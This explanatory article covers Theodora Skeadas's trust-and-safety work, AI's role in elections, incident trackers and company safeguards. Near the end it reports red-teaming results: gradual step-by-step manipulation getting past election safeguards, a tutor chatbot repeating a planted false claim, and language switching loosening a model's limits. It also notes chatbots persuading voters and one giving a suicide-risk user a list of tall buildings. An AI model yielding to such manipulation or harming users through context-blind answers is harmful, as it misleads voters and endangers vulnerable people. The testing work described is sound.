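# Theodora Skeadas on generative AI, elections and information integrity

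## Skeadas's work on elections and her views on AI risks

Theodora Skeadas is an American technology policy practitioner who works on online safety, disinformation and AI testing. She worked on public policy at Twitter until the layoffs of late 2022, then advised non-profits, governments and companies on subjects including election integrity. By March 2026 she was Head of Red Teaming at Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Her documented work on elections extends beyond AI and mostly concerns social media. Her most direct remarks on AI and voting date only from June 2026.

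Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. CIVICUS (2025), a global alliance of civil society groups, distinguishes deepfakes from "cheapfakes", which are made with low-tech tricks such as splicing a clip or labelling it falsely. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose, while misinformation is spread without that intent, and neither requires AI. Information integrity is the condition in which people can find accurate information and tell where it comes from. Trust and safety teams write and enforce a company's rules against harmful use of its service.

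### Booz Allen and Twitter

Skeadas traces her interest in these problems to her years in North Africa and Turkey. In a career guide she wrote for Harvard University in March 2026, she describes living in Morocco during the 2011 revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt, and in Turkey around the time of the 2013 Gezi Park protests. She saw people debate politics on platforms like Twitter, and saw governments block internet services to control that debate.

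She later spent six years at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, studying public sentiment, social movements and disinformation on social media for the US federal government. Her tools included sentiment analysis, which sorts large numbers of posts by the attitude they express. Much of the work concerned extremism, such as how ISIS recruited online. One project examined how Turks used digital media to organise around the 2017 constitutional referendum. As an analyst, she could describe what people were posting but, unlike Twitter, could not take down fake accounts.

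Skeadas spent two years on Twitter's global public policy team, where she ran some programmes and only supported others. This affects how much credit she should get for Twitter's election work.

Skeadas managed Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, the company's largest public consultative body. She described it in *Trust, Safety, and Responsible AI with Theodora Skeadas*, a June 2026 podcast episode from Inclusion Geeks. The council began in 2016, and she recalls that it had either 60 or 80 non-profit members worldwide. Its four permanent groups covered digital and human rights, child sexual exploitation, online safety and harassment, and suicide prevention and mental health. Twitter consulted members while it was still developing a product or policy, and Skeadas says their input shaped the result.

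None of the council's permanent groups dealt specifically with elections. The council was probably most useful to elections while Twitter was still drafting its rules. A member organisation in a country about to vote could warn that a draft harassment rule would miss the abuse that candidates there receive, or would also restrict ordinary campaigning. The council could only advise, and Twitter shut it down by email at the end of 2022.

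Skeadas also managed the trusted partners programme, which some biographies call a trusted flaggers programme. It worked case by case, giving journalists and human rights defenders timely help with problems such as impersonation, fraud and platform manipulation (the use of fake or coordinated accounts to distort what people see). In an election, most of the value of this help comes from its speed. If someone opens an account in a reporter's name and announces a false result on polling night, removing the account two days later achieves very little. Such a channel helps only the people who have access to it, and most voters and local candidates do not have it.

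Skeadas played a supporting role in Twitter's dedicated elections work. She led a knowledge management effort across the global civic integrity team, the staff concerned with elections and other civic processes, and supported the company's crisis response. Knowledge management is useful in this work because elections happen somewhere almost every month, and a team that has written down how a false story about polling hours spread in one country is better prepared for the next election elsewhere. She also helped with policy and consultation on how Twitter treated world leaders, some of whom are also candidates.

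Skeadas also supported the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium. When Twitter removed accounts belonging to a state-backed information operation, or covert influence campaign, the consortium shared data from the takedown with outside researchers, who could then examine the campaign and look for the same operators on other services. Because the data arrives after the removal, it helps little with the election in progress but more with the next one.

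Twitter didn't design these programmes for generative AI, but several of them could have covered a deepfake of a candidate, either as impersonation or as part of a state-backed campaign. Elon Musk took over the company in late 2022 and disbanded teams like Skeadas's around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November.

### Consulting, and her posts in 2026

After the layoffs, Skeadas worked independently on subjects including AI governance, government efforts against disinformation, journalist safety, information integrity and election integrity. According to the Integrity Institute's profile page *Theodora Skeadas*, her clients included the National Democratic Institute (NDI), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Partnership on AI. She also contributed to the Integrity Institute's *Technology Policy Tracker*, a database of technology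 bills and laws.

Two older biographies, the IAPP's *Theodora Skeadas* (for a 2025 privacy conference) and her Integrity Institute profile, give her title as Chief of Staff at Humane Intelligence. By March 2026 she was its part-time Head of Red Teaming. She worked full-time at the delivery company DoorDash, where she had been Community Policy Manager for nearly two years, writing trust and safety policy. She was also Co-Chair of the board of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that represents trust and safety workers, and chaired the advisory board of All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network for people who work on responsible technology. She was a part-time doctoral student in war studies at King's College London, researching whether just war theory, the body of ethics that governs conflict between states, can apply to online platforms.

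### What she has said about AI and elections

Her most detailed writing on politics online concerns violence against women and does not discuss generative AI. *Technology companies must make platforms safer for women in politics* (Skeadas and Schwalbe, August 2023) reports on an NDI study of what civil society groups want from platforms. Schwalbe and Skeadas explain the reasoning in a companion piece in *Platform Accountability*. They argue that online abuse of women in politics has a political purpose, which is to drive the individual woman out of public life and deter other women from entering it. On this view, the abuse damages an election long before polling day, when someone decides not to stand.

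The NDI team collected 563 recommendations from 24 civil society reports, 297 of them addressed to platforms. The most common theme among those 297 was transparency, at 28%, which called for platforms to publish how much gendered abuse users report and what happens to the reports. Customisation followed at 25%, with proposals such as a shield that filters abuse out of a woman's feeds, replies and direct messages into a separate dashboard, where she and people she trusts can review it. Only 8% concerned policy, meaning the platform's written rules.

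These percentages measure what advocates ask for, not whether it works. Schwalbe and Skeadas also argue that safety is good for business because it brings a broader user base, a better reputation with advertisers and less legal risk. They wrote this after discussing the business case with platform representatives, at a time when companies were dismantling trust and safety teams to save money. But they offer no revenue figures, so a finance department that had just made those cuts would have had little reason to reverse them.

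Skeadas discusses AI in the Gender Security Project's *Feminist Tech Geopolitics with Theodora Skeadas*, an undated interview from her time as Chief of Staff at Humane Intelligence. She recalls that women who were candidates, elected officials, journalists and activists faced online violence at the same time as campaigns of misinformation and disinformation. AI, she says, "can lower barriers to access for malicious actors". Together, these remarks suggest a fairly modest worry about elections, that AI makes existing kinds of abuse easier to produce, though she does not say this herself.

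She was franker about the companies. Trust and safety staff may share activists' aims, she said, but they have less standing than the engineers who build the product, and people above them change the priorities. She named Meta and X (formerly Twitter) as companies that had rolled back the work. She also retold a story from a Sri Lankan fellow panellist. Someone had photographed a young couple holding hands in a park and shared the picture without their consent. It damaged their reputations, but the platforms left it up because they did not consider it sexual. Skeadas concluded that communities should have more say over the rules. A moderator in California judging a fake picture of a candidate in Colombo would face the same problem, because what ruins a reputation with voters differs from place to place.

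In the Harvard guide of March 2026, Skeadas wrote that over her 13 years in the field she had observed a "degradation of trust in media and public institutions", an increase in disinformation, and a spread of hateful behaviour and violence. These changes had made the work harder, she wrote, but the task was still to keep online services free of illegal and harmful material while defending freedom of expression. She did not blame AI, and she gave no figures, so her account should be weighed as testimony from a well-placed observer. CIVICUS reached a compatible view of the 2024 and 2025 elections, concluding that the feared "deepfake election" did not happen but that cheapfakes, synthetic media and the algorithms that amplify them continued to erode public trust. Neither account separates AI's contribution to the loss of trust from that of other possible causes.

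Skeadas came closest to the subject of AI and elections in the June 2026 podcast, when she mentioned elections while discussing fraud in response to a question about critical thinking. She said older people are especially exposed to fraud because the campaigns are sophisticated and play on loneliness, and because some older users know the technology less well and accept more of what they see. She added that critical thinking matters most when information is meant to push someone towards a particular result, usually a financial one but sometimes "an electoral outcome".

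She mentioned elections in only one clause, and all her evidence was about fraud. The success of AI-assisted fraud is weak evidence that AI-assisted election manipulation also succeeds. A swindler who contacts ten thousand people needs only a few to pay. Someone trying to swing an election has to change or suppress enough votes to cover the margin, which is a lot of votes unless the race is very close, and has to do it while opponents campaign in the other direction.

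Her point about chatbots applies better to elections. She explained that language models predict likely text and that their developers do not train them to be entirely accurate. They are usually right, but users tend to treat every answer as verified knowledge. She added that models do worse in languages with less training text online. She did not apply this to voting, but a chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, even if nobody intended it. The risk is greater for voters who ask in a language in which the model is less accurate. In the terms used above, such an error is misinformation, and rules aimed at deceptive campaigns would not cover it.

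She then gave the example of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which she said people had used widely to make false footage of the war between Russia and Ukraine and of the US and Israeli war with Iran. Such footage matters because it changes what the public thinks of a conflict. She believed this misuse was part of the reason OpenAI had withdrawn Sora from general use, though she offered no source. One of the hosts had just admitted to being fooled by an AI-made prom photograph, posted with the message that anyone who could not spot the fake should get off the internet. Skeadas replied that by that standard no one would be left online, "because nobody can tell".

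If she is right, her advice needs to be more specific. She wants people to approach content "with a critical eye towards accuracy", but looking critically at a clip won't help once fakes look perfect. Voters can still check where the clip came from and who else vouches for it. These checks are the second half of information integrity, and they depend on companies and newsrooms supplying the evidence. Skeadas does say that companies must deploy their tools responsibly while users learn the tools' limits.

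She is not confident that companies will do it. Trust and safety teams grew after the 2016 US presidential campaign, when civic misinformation became a public issue, and again during the pandemic, but by her account many have shrunk since late 2022. She said outside regulation may make up some of the loss, but it takes time. She also distrusts the US federal government, one of the likely regulators. In the same conversation, she called it "increasingly authoritarian" and accused it of using surveillance technology to censor speech and to detain peaceful protesters.

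## How AI laws and election incidents are tracked

Skeadas helped build a policy tracker, which is a maintained list of bills, laws and rules on a subject. Newsrooms and research groups built incident trackers, which are maintained lists of reported cases in which someone used AI in or around an election. Much of the argument about how AI affected the 2024 elections relies on these incident trackers.

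### The Technology Policy Tracker

By 2023 several American civil society groups were keeping their own lists of technology bills. That summer, organisers from four groups began to merge the lists. The four were the Integrity Institute, Cambridge Local First (a local business association that Skeadas ran part-time), Tech Policy Press (an online publication) and Digital Policy Alert (a database of digital policy changes). The Integrity Institute lists Skeadas first among the contributors and Rehan Mirza, a technology policy researcher, second.

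The team released the first version as a spreadsheet in early 2024. Users liked its breadth, but some found it hard to navigate, and a small group of volunteers could not keep up with new legislation. That summer, new interns tagged all the existing entries, and the project automated its updates. A filter now selects technology bills from LegiScan, a database of all US legislation. Digital Policy Alert supplies regulatory developments and landmark court cases. The Integrity Institute offers the data to policymakers, researchers and advocates as a searchable directory, a set of summary charts and a raw spreadsheet. Users can filter the directory by theme, date of introduction, status and the body that introduced the measure.

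The Technology Policy Tracker spreadsheet, last updated in January 2025, has a tab for state AI laws but none specifically for elections. Another tab is labelled "Public Citizen", after the consumer advocacy group, and its contents may come from that group's own tracker, *State Legislation on Deepfakes in Elections*. Public Citizen's tracker is a better starting point for anyone who wants only election laws. The Technology Policy Tracker's automatic filter may also miss some election laws, since a bill that amends a state's election code to restrict "deceptive media" may not look like technology legislation.

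The team also analysed the 2023 bills. Child safety and AI got the most attention in Congress, and privacy and online safety got the most in the states. Disinformation got less attention, with the presidential election a year away.

Counts of deepfake laws can overstate how much protection elections have. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025* counted 174 state deepfake laws enacted from 2019 to mid-2025, 64 of them in 2025. That total includes deepfake laws of every kind, and many concern sexual images, on which 46 states had legislated by January 2026. States also can't always enforce the laws they enact. According to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*, a federal judge blocked enforcement of AB 2839, California's law on deceptive election content, on 2 October 2024, about five weeks before the presidential election. A policy tracker that recorded only whether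 a bill was signed would have missed that ruling.

### How an incident tracker works

Trackers first have to find cases, and their methods differ. The German Marshall Fund (GMF), a US think tank, uses Google news alerts and draws on other databases. Rest of World, a publication that covers technology outside the West, asked journalists in the countries concerned to look for examples, as GIJN's *How Rest of World Tracks AI Use in 2024 Elections* describes. The Abundance Institute collected about 46,000 news articles by keyword and read those whose headlines appeared on several sites, which favours widely covered stories.

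All these methods favour fakes that somebody noticed. GMF openly accepts this in its methodology for *Spitting Images*, which requires credible reporting on each case because a list of every deepfake online would be neither possible nor useful. This requirement excludes any fake that fools everyone. The map also relies mainly on English-language media, so it is unlikely to include a fake that circulates only in Bengali WhatsApp groups.

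The next step is to verify each case. Victoria Turk, features director at Rest of World, told GIJN that she did not think any detection tool was foolproof. Her team also consulted researchers and local fact-checkers, and did ordinary reporting, such as finding out whether the people in a video were in that place at that time. Chatbots are a poor substitute for these checks. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Brennan Center tests in which most popular chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Cases are easiest to confirm when the maker admits using AI, so the lists over-represent open and harmless uses.

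The last step is classification, which starts with deciding what counts as one case. GMF counts several deepfakes that tell the same story at about the same time as a single entry, and leaves out AI-written text. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combined two trackers and sorted uses by what people were doing, such as informing, dissenting or defaming. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) separates obvious from hidden uses, and promotional from derogatory ones. It found that political consultants and other creators kept their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational consequences. If that is right, failure to detect hidden fakes is not the only reason the trackers contain so few.

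### What the counts contain

The largest worldwide count of AI incidents in 2024 elections comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. A New York University team tried to build a full archive of AI in US political communication and ended with 71 examples (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, 2025). The team had to search Meta's and Google's ad archives by hand for a small grey "digitally created" label, because neither company included it in the data researchers can download.

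| Tracker | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| IPIE | 215 | Reported political uses of generative AI of all kinds, 50 countries, 2024 |
| GMF | 133 | AI audio, images and video around elections since September 2023; no text |
| WIRED | 78 | Known uses of AI for political content worldwide in 2024, including chatbot errors and some scams |
| New York University | 71 | AI in US political communication, including local races |
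| Purdue University | Just under 500 | Campaign material and ordinary users' posts, back to 2017 |

These totals measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. Purdue's is the largest mostly because its team included posts by ordinary users and went back seven years.

IPIE set out to capture every reported political use of AI, including voter targeting, and one in ten of its 215 incidents involved no content creation. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* therefore misdescribes the figure as "just 215 instances of AI-generated deepfake electoral disinformation". IPIE classed 69% of the incidents, about 148, as harmful, and CIVICUS itself notes a few lines later that 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial. Even 148 is too high as a count of deepfake disinformation, since a use of AI can do harm without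 being a deepfake. IPIE also says that reports "portrayed" these incidents as harmful, which doesn't mean anyone measured the harm. The correction strengthens CIVICUS's argument that deepfake disinformation was rarer than people had feared.

The finding that 80% of the countries had incidents also sounds bigger than it is, because one case was enough to count a country. India and the United States had 30 each, together more than a quarter of the total. Only eight countries had ten or more, and some had just one. CIVICUS suggests that thin press coverage, low internet use and limits on free expression may explain the low numbers. If so, the map partly reflects how much the press covered incidents in each country.

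### Half of WIRED's cases were not deceptive

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases that WIRED had collected. For each item, they asked whether its maker meant to deceive anyone and, if so, what it would have cost to make something similar without AI. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. Of the other 39, four were financial scams and 35 were deceptive political content. They estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each deceptive case. They also found that WIRED had listed a video with a hired stage actor as AI-made.

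Citing the 39 non-deceptive cases as harmless misreads the study. *WIRED data*, the case-by-case coding behind the essay, shows that 14 of them were chatbot errors, hateful rhetoric, or trolling and defamation. One is a pornographic deepfake of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Such a video may not be meant to make viewers believe something false, but it is the kind of abuse that Skeadas and Schwalbe argue drives women out of politics.

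Intent is also hard to judge from outside. Turk cited an AI-generated speech by Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, Imran Khan, as an example of a party using AI to reach its supporters. Kapoor and Narayanan list Khan's AI "victory speech" from jail under sowing discord or confusion, but mark it as not deceptive.

The best-known of the 78 cases is the Biden robocall. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters got a call from an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice asking them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, fined the man responsible $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call was prerecorded, so a human impersonator could have made it, for about $200 an hour by their estimate. They also doubt that it worked, since voters had to believe that the president was personally calling to ask them not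 to vote.

WIRED's list counts the robocall and an Indian MP's interview with a deepfake of himself as one entry each. The total number of entries therefore can't measure effect, since one fake could matter more than 200 others. Measuring the robocall's effect on the vote would require knowing how many people listened to it, how many believed it, and how many would have voted but stayed home because of it. An incident tracker doesn't record any of these figures.

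### Was AI a distraction in 2024?

In August 2024, Motyl and Gurley of the Integrity Institute argued in Tech Policy Press that AI was drawing attention away from bigger problems. Their article, *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, gives their own views, not those of Skeadas. They observed that the images that had mattered most that year, of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Biden's disastrous debate, were real. They argued that a fake does little harm until someone distributes it, and that social media platforms distribute divisive material widely whether a person or a machine made it. Those platforms had just laid off many of the staff who used to protect elections. In their view, AI worsens threats that platforms already know how to fight, and asking only AI companies for safeguards misses the main problem.

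Felix Simon and Sacha Altay made a broader case a year later in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), using decades of research on persuasion. One review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. Another experiment showed some 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. If professional campaigns with billions of dollars can barely influence people, a stray deepfake is unlikely to do better. Simon and Altay would rather focus attention on voter disenfranchisement, the intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists.

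This is strong evidence against the idea that AI swung national elections. It is weaker evidence about a last-minute fake in a close race, because experiments on months of ordinary advertising are a poor guide to the effect of a fake that leaves its target no time to reply. Days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, for example, audio deepfakes imitated a liberal party leader discussing vote rigging and higher beer prices.

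Brennen and colleagues agree with the sceptics that the worst predictions failed, but think it equally hasty to declare that misinformation is not an AI problem when so little data is available. They say even Purdue's collection, the largest they cite, is nowhere near representative of the AI-made political content online. They propose adding a field to the platforms' ad data to show whether an ad used AI, which would help a great deal with paid advertising but not with ordinary posts. In *Brave New Ballot*, IFES, a non-profit that supports elections abroad, raises a different objection to the sceptics, which is that AI can damage democratic processes without changing who wins.

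The clearest example of such damage is the liar's dividend, the benefit someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made. The tactic works without anyone making a deepfake, as long as people know that deepfakes exist. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that AI had inflated the size of Kamala Harris's crowds. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* records that he also falsely said a montage of his gaffes, released by the anti-Trump group the Lincoln Project, was AI-generated.

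Both sides can use the crowd claim as evidence. Motyl and Gurley cite it as a sign that accusations of AI use may matter more than the use itself, and suggest that exaggerated warnings feed distrust. But the accusation is plausible because the technology exists, so it also counts as a harm of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the liar's dividend is a real danger but leave it out of their argument. Incident trackers are poorly suited to measuring it. GMF deletes an entry if the material turns out to be authentic, so its total excludes real photographs that politicians call fake.

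Some of the evidence against alarm about AI in elections is also a reason to take the liar's dividend seriously. Simon and Altay cite a review of studies in 40 countries which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. It is easier to convince such people that a real recording is fake than to fool them with a fake. It is unknown whether Trump gained any votes this way. The Atlantic Council (2024) expected AI to add slowly to existing mistrust, and called the risk "more akin to a cancer than a heart attack".

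### The 2026 midterms and persuasive chatbots

By the US midterms of November 2026, campaigns were making substantial use of AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, but Chris Walker (2026) gives the same sum in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*. He adds that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Franz and Ridout (2026) note in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many of the ads did not disclose AI, because the rules differ from state to state. Dale Leal (2026) points out in *Political ads made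 with AI break into the midterms campaign* that there was no federal rule.

Ad spending indicates exposure better than a count of incidents does, because campaigns pay to put ads in front of people. Looking at spending also fits Motyl and Gurley's argument about distribution, because a campaign with an advertising budget can buy the audience that an anonymous deepfake lacks.

The ads do not seem to have decided many races. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas, and that Republicans took heavy losses up and down the ballot. AI attack ads therefore cannot be relied on to defeat a candidate. But election results alone cannot prove that the ads didn't sway voters, as the headline states. Talarico might have won by more without the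 deepfakes, and a bad year for Republicans would hide a small effect in their favour.

Many of the ads were too odd to pass as news. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, lists defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. Experts who spoke to Josephine Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, worried that voters would fall for fakes and also start to doubt what is real, an effect that the result of a Senate race does not measure.

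Foreign operations found another way to reach an audience. Ahmed writes that in October OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Because the operation relied on written articles, GMF's rules would exclude it.

Research on advertising may not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot can answer a voter's objections and an ad cannot. Digital Watch's *Campaigning in the age of generative AI* reports that experiments published in *Science* and *Nature* found chatbots could move a "non-trivial share" of undecided voters towards a chosen candidate. This is enough to reject the view that AI cannot persuade anyone about politics, but it does not show that AI can swing an election. Volunteers in an experiment have already agreed to the conversation, while most of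 a campaign's work is getting busy voters to agree to one. A changed opinion can also fade before polling day.

Some campaigns have already tried something similar. WIRED's list for 2024 includes Ashley, an AI caller that Democratic candidates used to phone voters. If such calls became common, incident trackers would probably miss most of them, because private conversations leave no public record for journalists to find.

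## What companies promised and how it can be checked

Because conversations with chatbots are private, the public relies heavily on companies' own accounts of their safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and the voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs make models that produce content, TikTok and Snap mainly run platforms where people share it, and Google and Meta do both. Model makers can refuse to produce a fake, but they lose track of any they do produce once the user saves the file. Platforms can limit a fake's audience but often can't tell whether AI made it.

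### Safeguards in the models

The simplest safeguard is a usage ban. In January 2024, OpenAI (2024) barred developers from using its models to build apps for political campaigning, or chatbots that pose as real candidates. Bans deter people who care about losing their accounts, but are much harder to enforce on models that users download and run themselves. Stability AI, which makes image generators, reported cutting off users of its online service who broke its rules. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, noted that Stability AI had not mentioned enforcement for its downloadable products.

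Companies can also make a model refuse certain requests. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Biden and the vice-presidential candidates in the month before the 2024 election. The figure leaves out requests that got through and users who went to another image generator. In the same month, about a million ChatGPT answers directed people to CanIVote.org, a voting information site backed by state election officials. OpenAI did not say how many answers about voting lacked the link.

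Model makers can also mark what they produce. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record of a file's origin to the file. SynthID, which Google developed, hides a watermark in the image. OpenAI now uses both, because a watermark can survive a screenshot and a C2PA record can hold more detail. But OpenAI concedes in its own guidance that a determined person can strip them out (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*).

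A missing mark also doesn't show whether a picture is genuine or AI-generated, because some tools add no marks. Watermarks are therefore a poor answer to the liar's dividend, since a politician can always claim that a real recording came from one of those tools. Signing genuine material is more useful, and Microsoft has tested ways for campaigns and news organisations to do it. But signing won't help with a voter's unsigned phone video of a gaffe, the sort of recording a politician would want to deny.

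### Safeguards on the platforms

TikTok and Meta label AI content by reading the marks that model makers attach and by requiring users to disclose realistic AI content. These labels work less well against people who want to deceive voters, because they can remove the mark and lie about the source. In 2024, Snap did not try to detect AI content and applied the same election rules to everything. That approach does not depend on identifying AI content, and it fits Motyl and Gurley's argument about distribution.

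Platforms can also remove content. TikTok told the Brennan Center that it had found over 97% of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity rules in the third quarter of 2024 before anyone reported them. That percentage excludes any videos TikTok missed, and the rules cover more than AI or elections.

A platform may also have a rule that it barely enforces. Hunsberger, Shah and Skeadas made this complaint about climate content in *Why Platforms Don’t Catch Climate Misinformation* (December 2025), which draws on a Harvard seminar of ten experts. They argue that trust and safety teams rank harms by how imminent, likely and severe they are, and neglect climate misinformation because its harm is likely and severe but not imminent. Platforms also fear a political backlash, and have no climate authority to follow as they followed health authorities during the pandemic. TikTok says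 it removes or suppresses climate misinformation, but the three write that enforcement "seemingly remains minimal", though they give no figures.

They do not extend this argument to elections. They mention the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol only as a contrast, because Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump's accounts within days.

### The AI Elections Accord

In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, technology companies launched the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary one-year pledge to act against deceptive AI election content. Its full title was the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, and its 27 signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

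The main assessment is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Its researchers used companies' replies to a May 2024 letter from Senator Mark Warner, their updates for the accord's website that September, and their answers to the centre's request in December. For each of these three sets of responses, they rated the eight commitments as "met", "partially met" or "not met", or marked a commitment as not applicable. For example, they did not expect the chip designer Arm to have a policy on deceptive posts. A company's final rating on each commitment was the best of its three ratings.

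The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains the standard. A company generally earned "met" if it claimed to have done most of the things that the accord gave as examples. The researchers accepted these claims as true and did not check them against outside information. OpenAI's ratings show how this worked:

| Commitment | Reply to Warner | Website update | December request | Final rating |
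|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology to limit deceptive content | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Assess models for election risks | Not met | Not met | Met | Met |
| Detect deceptive content | Partially met | Partially met | Met | Met |
| Respond to deceptive content | Met | Met | Partially met | Met |
| Work with other companies | Met | Partially met | Met | Met |
| Inform the public about policies and actions | Partially met | Met | Met | Met |
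| Engage with civil society and experts | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Educate the public | Met | Met | Met | Met |

The biggest change was on assessing models. OpenAI's first two reports did not mention risk assessments, so the researchers rated that commitment "not met" both times. In its answer to the December request, the company cited its red-teaming network, tests by the outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and its published reports on its models. The researchers then gave it a final rating of "met".

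Neither the two "not met" ratings nor the "met" rating is very reliable evidence of what OpenAI did. The company had already said publicly in January 2024 that it red-teamed new systems, so the "not met" ratings probably reflect an omission from its reports. The "met" rating is also doubtful, because the Brennan Center's notes on the reply list no election-specific test. Meta reported "extensive red-teaming" but got only "partially met" because it gave no details about deceptive election content. The reply that settled OpenAI's rating also came after the US election.

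Only Google and OpenAI were rated "met" on all eight commitments. X received one "met" rating, for its rules on misleading media, and the data storage company NetApp, which submitted nothing, received none. While 85% of signatories gave Warner some information, fewer than half supplied a website update or answered the centre's request. Missing reports accounted for 65.5% of the "not met" ratings, so a low score often means only that a company did not answer.

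The Brennan Center wants signatories of any future accord to pay into a common fund for independent audits, which outside experts would supervise. That would fix the most serious weakness, which is that a company can currently improve its score by writing a better letter. Even good audits would have missed accidental chatbot errors, because the accord covered only deliberate deception.

### From the 2024 policies to the 2026 midterms

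In 2024, AI companies mostly sent voters elsewhere for voting information. OpenAI referred them to CanIVote.org. Google restricted the election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer. In *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections*, Google promised to show official information at the top of its search results instead, using data from Democracy Works, a non-profit that works with election offices.

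By the 2026 midterms, both companies had moved towards answering voters' questions directly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now included Democracy Works data on registration, deadlines and polling places, with links to official sources, and live vote counts from the Associated Press. Google's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* promised data from the same two suppliers in its AI search features and in Gemini. Anthropic's plan was closer to the 2024 approach. Its chatbot, Claude, answers election questions, but a banner also sends users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works site.

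Better data should reduce errors. But a voter who gets an answer that looks complete has less reason to visit the official site, so the remaining errors may do more damage.

OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID alongside C2PA for images. It also began answering requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons, so that nobody mistakes them for photographs. This is a sensible compromise that leaves room for satire, though it covers only OpenAI's tools. Anthropic doesn't offer models that make images, audio or video.

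OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their rules on campaigning between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, OpenAI banned campaigning apps because it was still working out how persuasive its tools might be. In 2026 it still banned political ads and "scaled campaign messaging", but let campaigns use ChatGPT for planning, translation and everyday writing. Anthropic prohibited use for political campaigns in 2024, yet in its 2026 tests it treated requests for campaign content as legitimate. The evidence that chatbots can persuade some undecided voters has grown since 2024, which favours more caution. OpenAI's new line is defensible because translating a leaflet differs from running a persuasive chatbot, but much depends on how the company interprets "scaled".

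Anthropic published the most test results of the three. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests using 600 prompts, half of them harmful requests and half legitimate ones. Anthropic's models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. In simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, the figures fell to 94% and 90%. Gradual manipulation therefore seems to work better than a direct request. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, but other companies offered less. Bernard found in June that Meta's election statement included no safeguards for its AI chatbot, and that Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policy.

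### How outside testing works

Outsiders can test a chatbot without relying on the company's account of it, and Skeadas works on such testing at Humane Intelligence. UNESCO's playbook *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, which builds on the agency's work with Humane Intelligence, presents red teaming as an accessible way to find stereotypes, bias and other harms. Its examples concern gender-based violence that generative AI makes easier, a subject related to Skeadas's work on the abuse of women in politics.

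In September 2025, Weedon, Skeadas and Amos described one such exercise, a workshop at the TrustCon conference, in *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond*. The paper is about chatbots for education and therapy, not elections, but a test of voting information would also need the steps shown in the workshop.

The organisers first chose which harms to look for by imagining a chatbot as a "virtual therapist" and as a history tutor for students. They then recruited trust and safety workers, civil society advocates, academics and regulators as testers, taught them some techniques and gave them sample prompts. The testers developed their own scenarios.

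Judging the answers required context. One tester played a person with depression and asked for the tallest buildings in New York City. The chatbot gave an accurate list, which would have passed a simple fact-check but could have helped someone plan a suicide. Another tester told the history tutor that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders, and it repeated the false claim later in the conversation. When testers switched from English to Spanish, models that had kept to appropriate limits began giving unsolicited advice on infidelity.

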